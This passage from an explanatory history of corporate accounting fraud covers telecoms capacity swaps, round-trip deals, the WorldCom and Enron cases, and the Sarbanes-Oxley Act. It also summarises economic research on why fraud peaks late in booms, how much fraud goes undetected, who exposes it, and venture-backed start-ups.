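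Swaps can be sensible. If A has customers in California who need to reach Tokyo, trading for a route is much cheaper than laying a cable. The test is whether A would have bought the Pacific capacity if B had bought nothing in return, and an outsider usually cannot tell. Timing offers a clue, since a company that needs capacity has no particular reason to sign in the last hours of a quarter.

Bowen and colleagues mention that the SEC was investigating Global Crossing's swaps by 2002. In its official accounts, the company spread swap income over the life of the contracts, but it promoted a measure called "cash revenue" that counted all of it immediately. The SEC settled the case in 2005 without alleging fraud, and three former executives paid $100,000 each. The SEC accused another carrier, Qwest, of fraudulently recording more than $3.8 billion of revenue from swaps and other one-off sales,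 and Qwest paid $250 million.

### Vendor loans and round-trip deals

Equipment makers often lent customers the money to buy their equipment. This practice, called vendor financing, is lawful, and tractors and cars are also sold this way. By 2000 Lucent, the largest American maker of telephone equipment, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees. The sales were genuine, because the customers wanted the equipment and owed the money. But many of them were start-ups that could repay only if the boom continued. One of them, Winstar, went bankrupt in 2001 owing Lucent several hundred million dollars.

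A round-trip deal is a pair of transactions in which money goes out to a partner and comes back as sales. Suppose a company sells a switch for $10 million to a start-up carrier. If it lends the carrier the money on normal terms and expects repayment, that is vendor financing. If it privately promises never to collect the loan, it has given the switch away. If it pays the carrier $10 million for "consulting" it doesn't need, so that the carrier can order a switch it doesn't need either, the company has bought its own product. In the last two cases there is no real sale, although every invoice is real and the bank statements match the books.

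In 2001 Homestore, a property-listings website, overpaid suppliers for services on the understanding that they would spend the money on advertisements with the internet company AOL. AOL then bought advertisements from Homestore. Homestore used this indirect route to make the money harder to trace. Several of its executives pleaded guilty. AOL also made deals of its own that gave customers the means to pay for advertising they would not otherwise have bought, and in 2005 its parent company paid $300 million to settle the SEC's charges.

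Lucent shows how a company can move from disclosed loans to undisclosed concessions. In 2004 it settled SEC charges that it had wrongly recorded more than $1 billion of revenue in 2000, partly because salespeople had granted customers credits and other concessions in side agreements.

### WorldCom's line costs

WorldCom had grown from a small long-distance reseller in Mississippi into the second-largest long-distance company in the United States, mostly by buying other companies with its shares. It usually had to pay local telephone companies to carry its calls at either end. It also rented lines, often under long contracts that charged it whether or not anyone used them. WorldCom called these payments line costs, and they made up about half its expenses. Managers promised analysts that line costs would stay at about 42% of revenue.

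In 2000 revenue weakened, and WorldCom still had to pay rent on lines it had leased in expectation of growth. At first its accountants drew on reserves. A telephone company sets money aside for bills that have not yet arrived, and if it has set aside too much, it may use the excess to reduce its current costs. WorldCom released about $3.3 billion of these reserves in 1999 and 2000, much of it without evidence of an excess.

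When the reserves ran low, the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, began moving line costs into the capital account, as George Hudson had done with coke. If the company takes in 100 and pays 52 in line costs, recording 10 of the 52 as an investment lowers reported line costs to the promised 42 and raises reported profit by almost 10.

Sullivan argued that the unused lines were there to serve future customers, so their rent was part of the cost of winning those customers. But last month's rent gives a company nothing it can use next month, so accounting rules treat it as an expense even if the company expects to use the lines later. Between January 2001 and March 2002, WorldCom moved about $3.8 billion of line costs from expenses to assets. Without those transfers, it would have reported a loss for the period.

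Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, found the entries in the spring of 2002. While checking capital spending, her team came across large sums labelled "prepaid capacity" that nobody could explain or document. Sullivan asked her to postpone the audit until later in the year. She went instead to the head of the board's audit committee, and on 25 June WorldCom disclosed the false entries. In July it filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. The final estimate of its false accounting was about $11 billion. Sullivan pleaded guilty and testified against the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, who received 25 years in prison.

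### Enron Broadband

The energy company Enron entered the fibre business in the late 1990s. At a conference in January 2000, its executives told analysts that the network ran on Enron's own software, which let customers order capacity whenever they needed it instead of renting a line for years. Jeffrey Skilling, then Enron's president, valued the new business at $29 billion. Enron's shares rose by about a quarter that day.

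Prosecutors later said that the software did not work as described and that its most impressive features were still in development. Kenneth Rice, who ran the business, pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 2004. Five of his colleagues went on trial in 2005. Their lawyers argued that the technology was real and that the dispute was about jargon. The jury acquitted on some counts and could not agree on the others, although some of the defendants pleaded guilty years later. Terms such as "intelligent network" had no settled meaning, so prosecutors had to establish what the executives had claimed before they could show that it was false.

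Customer numbers would have given investors a better picture of Enron's video venture than its announced deal or reported profit. In July 2000, Enron announced a 20-year agreement with the video-rental chain Blockbuster to send films to people's homes, but the service reached only a trial of about a thousand households. Enron still recorded about $110 million of profit by selling a claim on the venture's future earnings to investors, whose money it had in effect promised to repay. The venture ended in March 2001, and Enron went bankrupt that December.

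### Analysts, auditors and underwriters

Wall Street analysts were supposed to examine companies on behalf of investors, but their banks earned far more from selling companies' shares than from research. Jack Grubman of Salomon Smith Barney, the most influential telecoms analyst, earned about $20 million a year, advised WorldCom's managers and kept recommending its shares until shortly before the company collapsed. Henry Blodget of Merrill Lynch called the internet company InfoSpace a "powder keg" in a private email while his bank gave it a top rating. *Priceline*, a trade-press report from Internet News, describes how Blodget promoted Priceline, then changed his view of its ticket business the day after the company announced disappointing revenue.

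Underwriters also wanted companies to report high revenue, because it justified a high share price. Alan Meckler, the head of Internet.com, told Kahn that some banks had refused to take his company public unless he counted barter as sales. Banks also gave shares in hot new issues to executives whose business they wanted, and Ebbers made about $11 million from them. As in 1961, the public mostly had to buy later at a higher price.

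Auditors depended for income on the companies they audited. The online bookseller Varsitybooks dismissed KPMG in October 1999 for objecting to its classification of warehouse and shipping costs as marketing, then hired PricewaterhouseCoopers, which approved the classification. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen, which also audited WorldCom, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. At WorldCom, the audits also failed because managers withheld records and the auditors relied too much on the company's own controls. The auditors missed entries of hundreds of millions of dollars that had no invoices behind them.

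Odlyzko summarises the popular explanation of the internet bubble as "Those in positions to notice were paid a lot not to notice", and considers it incomplete. Sceptics with nothing to gain from the boom published good figures, but the market ignored them, as happened with the traffic estimates of 1998 and Nash's railway figures 150 years earlier. But even if gatekeepers make honest mistakes about the future, they still have a duty to check the past, and the law treated them more severely for failing to do so.

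In May 2001 a group of banks sold nearly $12 billion of WorldCom bonds. They later argued that they weren't liable under the Securities Act of 1933 because they had taken reasonable care by relying on the auditors. In December 2004 federal judge Denise Cote ruled that a bank could not rely on audited figures if it had seen warning signs. She said a jury could find such a sign in WorldCom's reported line costs, which were a much smaller share of revenue than AT&T's and Sprint's. The banks settled for about $6 billion, and the former directors paid more than $20 million of their own money.

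### New rules for revenue

The SEC had begun to act on how internet companies reported revenue before the crash. In October 1999 its chief accountant sent the accounting standards board a list of twenty problems with the companies' accounts. In *Letter From the Chief Accountant*, Turner (1999) gave top priority to several of these, including gross revenue and barter advertising, because investors so often valued internet shares by revenue.

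In December 1999 the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 101* set four conditions for recording a sale. The seller must have persuasive evidence of an agreement, must have delivered, must have set a fixed or determinable price, and must be reasonably sure of collecting the money. The last condition separates sound vendor loans from doubtful ones, because a seller that lends to a customer who is unlikely to repay cannot yet record the sale. The bulletin also warns about side agreements and says that companies may need to tell investors when they give customers longer to pay.

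To decide whether a company could report gross revenue, accounting standard-setters asked whether it was a principal, selling on its own account, or an agent, arranging a sale for somebody else. The bulletin gives the example of a website that takes orders for another company's $175 product and keeps $25. Because the website never owns the goods and has no responsibility for returns, it should report revenue of $25. A fuller test followed in 2000, and *Guidance on identifying agency arrangements* (2007), a staff paper from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), reproduces much of it. Signs that a company is a principal include responsibility to the customer for the product, the risk of being left with unsold stock and freedom to set the price. A fixed fee or commission suggests that it is an agent.

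One of its examples is a ticket reseller that commits to buying a certain number of seats from an airline, pays for them whether or not it can resell them, and sets its own prices. That company may report the full $200 as revenue, even though the airline provides the flight. A rival that sells seats on commission reports $20. Both serve the same customer and earn the same amount, so the test did not make their revenue comparable, but the difference did at least reflect who would lose money if the seats went unsold. Priceline went on reporting the full price of its name-your-own-price sales for years.

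Standard-setters have since simplified the question. Under current American rules, a company is a principal if it controls the product or service before the customer receives it, according to Deloitte's *General Considerations*, a guide for accountants. Companies must still judge what counts as control, especially for software and intangible services.

The new American rule on barter let a company count exchanged advertisements as revenue only if it had a record of selling similar space for cash. Britain's Urgent Issues Task Force was stricter. It required similar cash sales within six months of the exchange, and substantially all the company's advertising revenue had to be in cash. Both rules came too late to help people who had bought internet shares in 1999, but they worked well and cost little to apply because anyone with the company's books could check compliance.

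### The analyst settlement

In April 2003 ten large banks paid about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their research had misled investors. Blodget paid $4 million and Grubman $15 million, and the SEC barred both from the industry for life. The banks agreed to stop basing analysts' pay on the investment-banking business they brought in, to keep analysts out of sales pitches, and to give customers independent research for five years.

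Analysts became more willing to tell investors to sell. But Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that share prices reacted less to recommendations after the rules changed, which suggests that the recommendations had become less informative overall. Critics had warned of something like this, because banking fees had paid for the research. Once banks could no longer use research to win business, they had less reason to fund it, especially on small companies. By 2005 investors were less likely to read a dishonest report on an obscure technology company, but it was also harder to find any report on one.

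### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress had been debating audit reform since Enron's bankruptcy, and WorldCom's announcement ended the debate. Five weeks later, on 30 July 2002, President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It created a public board to inspect auditors, who had previously reviewed one another. It barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, and required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to hire the auditors. The Act also protected employees who reported fraud.

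Chief executives and finance chiefs now had to certify the accounts personally, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully signing false ones. The requirement was aimed at executives like Ebbers, who said at his trial that he had not understood the accounting. Prosecutors still had to prove that an executive knew the accounts were false. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to be tried for false certification, said that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

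Most of the complaints were about Section 404, which requires managers to report each year on whether the company's internal controls work and requires the auditor to check. This might have caught the fraud at WorldCom, where a few people at headquarters could move $500 million with no paperwork. But the SEC had estimated that it would cost the average company about $91,000 a year, and a survey of finance executives put the first year's cost at more than $4 million. Much of that expense is the same for a small company as for a large one.

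Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2005 that Congress had rushed through ideas that existing research did not support, such as the ban on consulting. Peter Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, tested the law more directly by comparing otherwise similar companies just above and just below the size at which the section applied. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had hoped. They also lost market value, so investors seem to have thought that the better accounts were not worth the cost, at least for small companies. Iliev's method cannot measure the section's effect on companies the size of WorldCom, where the costs are small compared with the possible losses.

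The number of new stock market listings in the United States had already fallen from about 380 in 2000 to about 80 in 2001, the year before Congress passed the Act, but critics also blamed the Act for the shortage of new listings. Their argument persuaded legislators. In 2010 Congress permanently excused the smallest listed companies from the auditor's check on internal controls, and in 2012 it excused most newly listed companies for up to five years.

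## Why fraud peaks late in a boom

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act without settling why so much fraud had come to light just after the internet boom ended. Dot-coms seem to have falsified their accounts less than telecoms companies did, even though dot-coms had the most excited investors. That is evidence against the popular explanation, which was that excited investors stop asking questions. Economists spent the following years trying to work out when fraud is profitable, how common it is and who catches it.

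### When lying pays

In *Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (2007), University of Minnesota finance professors Povel, Singh and Winton modeled whether fraud would still be more common in good times if everyone involved, including investors, were rational.

In the model, each investor meets one company that wants money. Some companies are good, meaning an investor can expect to profit from them, and the rest are bad. Only a company's manager knows which kind it is, and every manager wants the money because running a funded company brings pay and status. The investor sees a free public report, such as accounts or a press release, which is either favourable or unfavourable. Good companies usually get favourable reports and bad companies usually don't. The manager of a bad company can cheat, which makes a favourable report more likely but takes effort and risks punishment. After reading the report, the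 investor can fund the company, turn it down, or pay for a check that reveals the truth.

A manager gains from a false report only if investors treat good and bad reports differently. A false report is useless if investors check every company, because the check will expose it, and unnecessary if they fund every company. Fraud happens between these extremes, when investors trust good news but still worry about bad news.

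### An example with numbers

Suppose that funding a good company earns the investor 1, funding a bad one loses 1, and a check costs 0.2. The check saves a loss of 1 if the company turns out to be bad, so it is worth paying for when the chance of that is more than 20%. An investor who is at least 80% sure that a company is good will fund it unchecked. (An investor who is less than 20% sure will not bother with a check and will turn the company down.)

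Suppose also that good companies get favourable reports 80% of the time, honest bad companies 20% of the time, and cheating bad companies 60% of the time. If investors think that 60 of every 100 companies are good, they expect favourable reports from 48 good companies and, if nobody cheats, from 8 of the 40 bad ones. A company with a favourable report is then 86% likely to be good, so investors would fund it without checking. But that gives every bad company a reason to cheat. If all 40 did, 24 of them would get favourable reports, and a company with a favourable report would be only 67% likely to be good. Investors would then check, which would make cheating pointless.

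The two sides balance when 10 of the 40 bad companies cheat. Twelve bad companies then get favourable reports, a company with such a report is exactly 80% likely to be good, and investors check some of these companies and trust the others. In general, the share of bad companies that cheat in this situation is

(1/δ) × [γ × μ/(1−μ) × m/(L−m) − β]

where μ is the share of companies that investors think are good, m is the cost of a check and L is the loss from funding a bad company. The chances of a favourable report are γ for a good company and β for an honest bad one, and cheating adds δ to the second. Here that gives 2.5 × (0.8 × 1.5 × 0.25 − 0.2), or 25%.

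Povel and his colleagues divided investors' possible beliefs into five ranges, which they called regimes. Each regime applies when investors think a certain share of companies are good, and the last three columns of the table give that share at three different costs of checking.

| Regime | What investors do | Bad companies that cheat | Check costs 0.2 | Check costs 0.1 | Check costs more than 0.5 |
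|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-Trust | Fund nobody unchecked | None | Below 50% | Below 69% | Below 20% |
| Skeptical | Trust some favourable reports | Some, rising with optimism | 50–75% | 69–87% | 20–43% |
| Trust-Signals | Trust every favourable report and no unfavourable one | All | 75–89% | 87–95% | 43–67% |
| Optimistic | Trust favourable reports and let some unfavourable ones pass | Some, falling with optimism | 89–94% | 95–97% | 67–80% |
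| Fund-Everything | Fund everybody unchecked | None | Above 94% | Above 97% | Above 80% |

Fraud can disappear at the top of a boom because investors explain bad news away. If they think 95 of every 100 companies are good, they might expect unfavourable reports from 19 good companies that had bad luck and from 4 of the 5 bad ones. A company with an unfavourable report is then still 83% likely to be good, so it can raise money without lying. Povel and colleagues used this reasoning to explain the difference in fraud between the dot-coms, whose investors hardly cared about results, and the telecoms companies, whose investors were keen but still read the accounts. Andrew Winton, one of Povel's co-authors, said in the Carlson School of Management's *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism* (2013) that "If investors are really optimistic, there's no need to commit fraud".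 This overstates the case, since some dot-coms inflated their revenue with barter and round-trip deals.

The last column of the table covers checks so expensive that nobody uses them. Every bad company then commits fraud when investors think about half of all companies are good, which is a middling market, not a boom. So in this model, fraud is most common in good times because investors can check companies, do so in ordinary times, and stop when they feel confident.

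### Cheaper checks, better reports and stiffer penalties

Cheaper checks reduce fraud when investors are wary, but can increase it when they are confident. At a belief of 60%, halving the cost of a check to 0.1 reduces the share of bad companies that cheat from 25% to none. At a belief of 95%, the same change raises the share from none to about 94%. Investors who had been funding every company now find it worth investigating those with unfavourable reports, so bad companies have a reason to cheat to get favourable ones. Povel and colleagues suggested that something like this happened in the 1990s, when better computing and communications made companies easier to examine.

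The investor in this example is still better off with cheap checks, because only 5 companies in 100 are bad. The investor funded all five when checks were expensive. Now that checks are cheap, most of the five lie, but the checks catch some of them. Fraud can therefore rise while fewer bad companies get money, so a count of frauds can be a misleading measure of harm.

More accurate public reports can also increase fraud. Suppose new accounting rules cut an honest bad company's chance of a favourable report from 20% to 10%. If cheating still raises that chance by 40 percentage points and investors think 60% of companies are good, the share of bad companies that cheat doubles to 50%. Out of 100 companies, 12 of the 40 bad ones still get favourable reports, because the extra cheating offsets the better accounting.

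Povel and colleagues concluded that a disclosure rule reduces fraud only if it makes cheating itself harder. The fixed headings in Britain's railway accounts of 1868 probably did make it harder. The three economists were less hopeful about Sarbanes-Oxley, because they thought investors might trust the improved accounts, check less, and so leave more room for fraud.

The penalty for fraud does not appear in the formula. A somewhat stiffer penalty makes managers more reluctant to cheat, so investors check less often, which makes cheating tempting again. The penalty reduces fraud only when it is so large that no bad company would risk cheating even if investors trusted every favourable report. Stiffer penalties might reduce fraud more in practice, because the model leaves out people who are simply honest or easily frightened.

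### The surprise at the end of a boom

So far, everyone in the model has known how many companies are good. In practice people judge by recent experience, which is out of date at the end of a boom. Suppose investors and managers all believe 85% of companies are good, but good opportunities have become scarce and only 50% are. When people hold that belief, every bad company cheats, so everyone expects 15 cheats in every 100 companies when there are actually 50.

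Investors lose far more than they expected. They expected about 12% of the companies they funded solely because of a favourable report to be bad, but 43% are. If they had known the truth, they would have checked every company, and none would have cheated.

Even managers who commit fraud are surprised when the boom turns out to be over, because each knows that their own company is in trouble but not how many others are, and the others are all publishing favourable reports. The false reports also delay the discovery, because people use them to help judge whether the boom is still on. Povel and colleagues cite WorldCom, whose false results put pressure on rivals that could not see how it was doing so well.

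Fraud can also start as a boom cools. In a Fund-Everything market, a company can announce its losses openly, as eToys did. If some poor results then reduce investors' confidence from 96% to 88%, they begin to scrutinize unfavourable reports, and a company that was candid about its losses last year now needs to show a profit. This seems to me the most useful part of the model for anyone watching a boom, because it places the danger when investors start asking for results again, rather than at the height of enthusiasm.

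The record of exposed frauds may make fraud look more tied to booms than it is. In a weak market, investors may turn down every company with an unfavourable report without paying for a check, even though some of those companies are good. A good company that has had bad luck then has a reason to fake a favourable report, so that investors will take a closer look. Investors then find a sound business, so nobody loses money and nobody has much reason to investigate. If good companies do lie in bad times, most of those lies will be missing from the record.

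The model cannot show how much fraud there is or when a particular boom will turn, because nobody can observe the beliefs it depends on and the numbers in the example are invented. It also leaves out gatekeepers and assumes that investors could check if they wanted to. That assumption fits fund managers buying telecoms shares better than the farmers who bought United Wireless certificates by post.

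### Testing the model on new listings

Wang, Winton and Yu (2010), in *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*, tested the idea on 3,297 American companies that went public between 1995 and 2005. As the model predicts, they found that the likelihood of fraud rose when investors were optimistic about a company's industry but fell when they were extremely optimistic.

Fraud peaked late in booms partly because investors monitored companies less closely in good times. Executives' short-term pay, which also varied with investors' optimism, affected fraud too. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's share price has more to gain from a lie that goes undetected for a year.

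Nobody can observe frauds that stay hidden, so the researchers had to estimate both the chance that a company cheats and the chance that someone catches it. Estimates of this kind depend on correctly assuming that some features of a company affect one chance and not the other. The sample also covers only one technology boom. The companies with the most excited investors were probably mostly dot-coms, so something else peculiar to dot-coms could explain the drop in fraud among them.

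Tracy Wang concluded that the time to look for fraud is during a boom. As a result, according to the Carlson School of Management, SEC economists were reviewing how and when the agency used its resources.

### How much fraud stays hidden

The number of frauds detected is the number committed multiplied by the chance of detection, so anyone who knew that chance could calculate the total. The collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, gave economists an unusual opportunity to estimate the chance of detection.

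Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American public companies. When Enron failed, they all had to find new auditors, who had every reason to be suspicious. Journalists and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) also searched Andersen's old clients for similar frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 of those clients with 2,404 companies that had used other auditors. They counted only frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred anyone from starting them.

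Suppose investigators find fraud at 9% of Andersen's former clients but only 3% of other companies. If both groups committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients caught every case, then ordinary scrutiny catches one fraud in three. From the actual figures, the economists estimate that 33% of frauds are detected in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

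Although Enron and WorldCom were Andersen clients, Andersen's clients as a group did no worse than other companies on any of the eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting that Dyck and colleagues checked for 1998 to 2000. This supports the assumption that they were no more dishonest than other companies. Between 2004 and 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups again had similar rates of exposed fraud. The assumption that the scrutiny caught everything is certainly too strong, but correcting it would raise the estimate of how much fraud stays hidden.

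In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that was later detected. Dividing that share by the chance of detection gives the study's main estimate, that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud each year, with an interval of 7% to 14%. The figure for material accounting violations, deliberate or not, was 41%.

The 10% estimate depends on the choice of detection rate. Dyck and colleagues took a rate of one third from 168 corrections to published accounts and only 21 frauds that auditors exposed, then applied it to securities lawsuits in general. Lawsuits alone gave a detection rate of 47%, which would lower the estimate to about 7%. They preferred one third because new auditors are unlikely to uncover misconduct such as price fixing by the auction house Sotheby's, which counts as securities fraud if the company hides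 it from shareholders.

These are also alleged frauds. Companies nearly always settle such cases, partly because their directors' insurance does not pay if a court convicts them. So no court ruled on scienter, and some of the 10% were probably careless misrepresentations. The companies all had more than $750 million in assets. When the economists repeated the test on smaller public companies, they found that an even larger share of the securities fraud stayed hidden. The sample included no private companies.

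The figures support the idea that fraud peaks late. The share of large companies committing fraud that later came to light was 2.9% in 1998 and 1999, 4.8% in 2000 and 2001, and 2.7% in 2002 and 2003. If a third of frauds are detected, the true peak was nearly 15%. But this assumes the same detection rate for every year. If investigations after Enron caught an unusually large share of the frauds from 2000 and 2001, the peak was lower than this estimate. By contrast, the share of companies correcting their accounts rose from 7% to 18% and stayed there after the boom.

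Dyck and colleagues used their estimate to reconsider whether Sarbanes-Oxley cost too much. They put the cost of fraud to shareholders at 1.6% of the value of American public companies each year, or $254 billion in 2004, and the cost of complying with the Act at $19.9 billion a year. On those figures, the Act would pay for itself by reducing the share of companies committing fraud from 10% to 9%, though they did not claim that it had done so. The cost of hidden fraud is the least certain of these figures because it comes from the poor share performance of companies whose accounts merely looked suspicious.

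### Who exposes fraud

In an earlier study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to identify who had begun to expose each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press usually calls the whistleblower.

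The company itself revealed the fraud in about 30% of cases, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. This helps explain why frauds surface in a bust. A new chief executive has no reason to protect the old one's figures, and a company that has run out of money has to open its books to potential lenders and investors.

Outsiders or individual employees exposed the other 152 frauds.

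| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators, such as those for health or energy | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Analysts accounted for most of the rest. The figure for short sellers is partly a guess, because they rarely identify themselves. The researchers credited them with a case whenever bets against the company had risen sharply in the three months before the news.

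The people the law appoints to find fraud did worse at it than people who came across it at work. An employee or an industry regulator may learn about a fraud with almost no effort, while a shareholder has to look for it. This is a problem for the model of Povel and his colleagues, in which the investor does the checking, though a study like this one would never include a fund manager who quietly declines to invest.

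Employees and auditors had reason to keep quiet about fraud. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed. Auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client half the time, compared with about 15% of the time for auditors of fraudulent companies who exposed nothing. Journalists who broke such a story were more likely than their colleagues to move to a better job, and journalists accounted for 24% of the cases when the researchers gave more weight to larger frauds.

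Financial rewards made employees more likely to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. Successful claimants in the study collected an average of $46.7 million each. Employees have less incentive to report a company that lies only to investors, unless someone offers a similar reward for doing so.

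After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the share of cases that auditors exposed rose from 6% to 24%. Dyck and colleagues linked this to a new auditing standard from October 2002. They found no sign that Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protections had any effect, but their data end in 2004, which gave the protections little time to work. Their method also cannot show who prevents fraud, because a false entry that a board or auditor stops before publication never becomes a case in their data.

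### How enforcement can synchronise frauds

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Everlasting Fraud* that waves of fraud happen in busts as well as booms, so optimism can't be the only cause. They propose a cause that doesn't depend on how well business is going.

In one model, a manager decides each quarter how much to inflate the company's profits. Each undetected lie makes investors less sure what the company's past reports mean, so they give more weight to the newest one, which makes the next lie more valuable. The added uncertainty also makes the regulator more likely to investigate the company, because it tries to clear up as much uncertainty as it can with limited resources.

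Now suppose there are three companies with high, moderate and low levels of hidden fraud. The regulator concentrates on the worst, whose manager becomes cautious. The managers of the other two see that nobody is watching them and inflate their profits faster, until all three companies have about the same amount of hidden fraud. In a simulation in an earlier version of *Everlasting Fraud* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022), the middle company caught up after about six periods and the one with the least fraud after eleven. When the regulator caught the worst offender, that company's hidden fraud fell to zero and the regulator turned to the others. The punished company was no longer being watched and soon began to cheat again.

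In this model, enforcement stops the worst fraud, but it also brings companies into step that would otherwise have been at different stages, so their frauds come to light close together. Using data from 1999 to 2017, Fang and colleagues estimated that companies' levels of fraud converge about six quarters after a detection. They also estimated that fraud persists even though managers face penalties of nearly three times the amount of the fraud. Catching a company costs the regulator fairly little, but the regulator has little reason to act while the hidden fraud is small.

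The evidence for this is indirect. The researchers measured uncertainty by the size of the share price swings that options traders expected. Those expected swings fell sharply after companies admitted to fraudulent accounts, but traders also expect big swings when a company has a risky product. In the 2022 version of the paper, companies with more uncertainty were more likely to have a fraud exposed, and their uncertainty then grew more slowly than other companies' did. Uncertainty that has risen for any reason tends to fall back, which would produce much the same result. Fang and colleagues answered that the pattern was stronger where a wave of fraud had recently surfaced in the same industry.

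The estimated chance of detection was 0.7% a quarter for the third of companies with the least uncertainty and 0.9% for the rest. I would expect a larger gap if regulators concentrate on the worst cases. The model also doesn't include booms, so it cannot explain why exposed frauds were so common in 2000 and 2001 in particular. It could still be right about what happens afterwards, when a regulator busy with a few huge cases has less time for everybody else.

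### The cycle of scandals and rules

Parliament passed the railway accounts law of 1868 after a crash, and Congress passed the Securities Act and Sarbanes-Oxley after later crashes. To see how general this pattern is, Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018), in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, searched leading newspapers and legal records covering 26 countries from 1800 to 2015. They counted 2,244 corporate scandals and 1,081 new regulations.

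They then tested whether past scandals help predict new regulation after accounting for past regulation, and vice versa. Scandals predicted later regulation, as one would expect, but regulation also predicted later scandals. The results held after controlling for economic growth, inflation and financial crises, but were weaker when the researchers looked only at accounting scandals and accounting rules.

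Scandals can follow new rules even if the rules do not cause fraud, and Hail and colleagues offer several explanations. Officials may fail to enforce a new rule, or managers may shift their misconduct to something the rule does not cover. A new rule may also classify as misconduct something companies were already doing, so that a practice nobody reported one year becomes a scandal the next. In that last case the rule would be a success, but counting scandals would not distinguish it from a failure.

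Newspapers also became more interested in scandal. The researchers found about 4 scandals a year before 1970 and 33 a year afterwards. Frequent events are hard to put in order, and in the later period neither scandals nor regulation helped to predict the other. In separate analyses by country, scandals led to regulation in 14 of the 26, and regulation was followed by scandals in 15. In a post on an Oxford law blog, Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2017) said that their results cast doubt on whether regulation serves the public, but that they could not say how to break the cycle.

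In *Law, Bubbles, and Financial Regulation* (2014), the law professor Erik Gerding argues that a boom weakens the rules meant to restrain it, so they are weakest when the most money is at stake. Rising prices make old rules look unnecessary, and the industry has more money to lobby against them. Companies also comply less carefully because few people are losing money and complaining.

Rules against fraud were both loosened and tightened during the internet boom. In 1995, the year the boom took off, Congress made it harder for shareholders to sue by requiring them to produce evidence before they could demand a company's documents. It wanted to discourage frivolous lawsuits, which were a real problem. Shareholders' lawyers were found to have exposed only 3% of frauds, but that figure comes entirely from the years after the change, so it doesn't show how many they would have exposed under the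 old rules. The SEC tightened its rules on revenue in December 1999, three months before the Nasdaq peaked.

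## Private start-ups and crypto tokens, 2003–2023

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act mainly covered publicly traded companies. Over the next two decades, young technology companies increasingly put off listing because private investors would give them all the money they needed. According to figures cited in *Private Company Lies* (Pollman, 2020), the typical start-up backed by venture capital (funds that buy stakes in young companies) was five years old when it listed in 1999 and ten in 2019.

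In 2012 Congress made it easier for companies to stay private. It raised the number of shareholders at which a company had to publish regular accounts from 500 to 2,000, as long as fewer than 500 of them lacked the wealth or expertise to count as "accredited" investors. It also stopped counting employees who had received shares as pay. In 2013 a venture capitalist found only 39 start-ups that claimed to be worth $1 billion or more, and called them unicorns, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Taming Unicorns* (2021). ECGI's *Untamed Unicorns* counts more than 1,500, together worth over $4 trillion.

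### Why private companies escape scrutiny

Rule 10b-5 forbids lying to buyers of private shares as well as public ones, but lies about private companies are harder to detect. A company that sells shares only to accredited investors doesn't have to give them any specific information. It can show them unaudited figures, or none at all. Private investors valued the office-rental company WeWork at $47 billion in 2019. Its valuation fell by 70% almost as soon as it published the information required for a stock market listing.

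Short sellers have few ways to bet against a private company. They bet against a share by borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. Levine (2025) points out in *Bet on or Against the Unicorns* that shares in private start-ups don't trade freely, so there are none to borrow.

Suppose the fruit-sorting company asks twenty venture funds for $10 million, and nineteen suspect that its machine doesn't work. If its shares traded on an exchange, the nineteen could sell or bet against them, and the price would fall. But a private company can raise the money from the twentieth fund alone. The others gain nothing by publishing their doubts, and founders may avoid a fund that criticises start-ups. Matthew Wansley, the law professor who wrote *Taming Unicorns*, compares this to an auction that an especially credulous bidder can win.

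Funds also had reasons not to check hard. A fund that puts $5 million into each of twenty start-ups may make its whole profit from one that returns $300 million. If a start-up is a fraud, the fund loses $5 million, the same as it would on an honest failure, but it may miss the $300 million if it spends a month checking and a rival takes the deal. Sought-after founders could therefore choose investors who asked for less information.

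Some scholars, including Platt in *Unicorniphobia* (2023), think the alarm about unicorns is overdone. Wansley himself accepted in 2021 that it was unclear whether unicorns were more prone to scandal than public companies. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It identifies 614 American venture-backed start-ups, founded since 2000, that faced allegations of fraud beginning before any stock market listing. Among start-ups that had raised at least $10 million, the share committing such fraud rose from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021.

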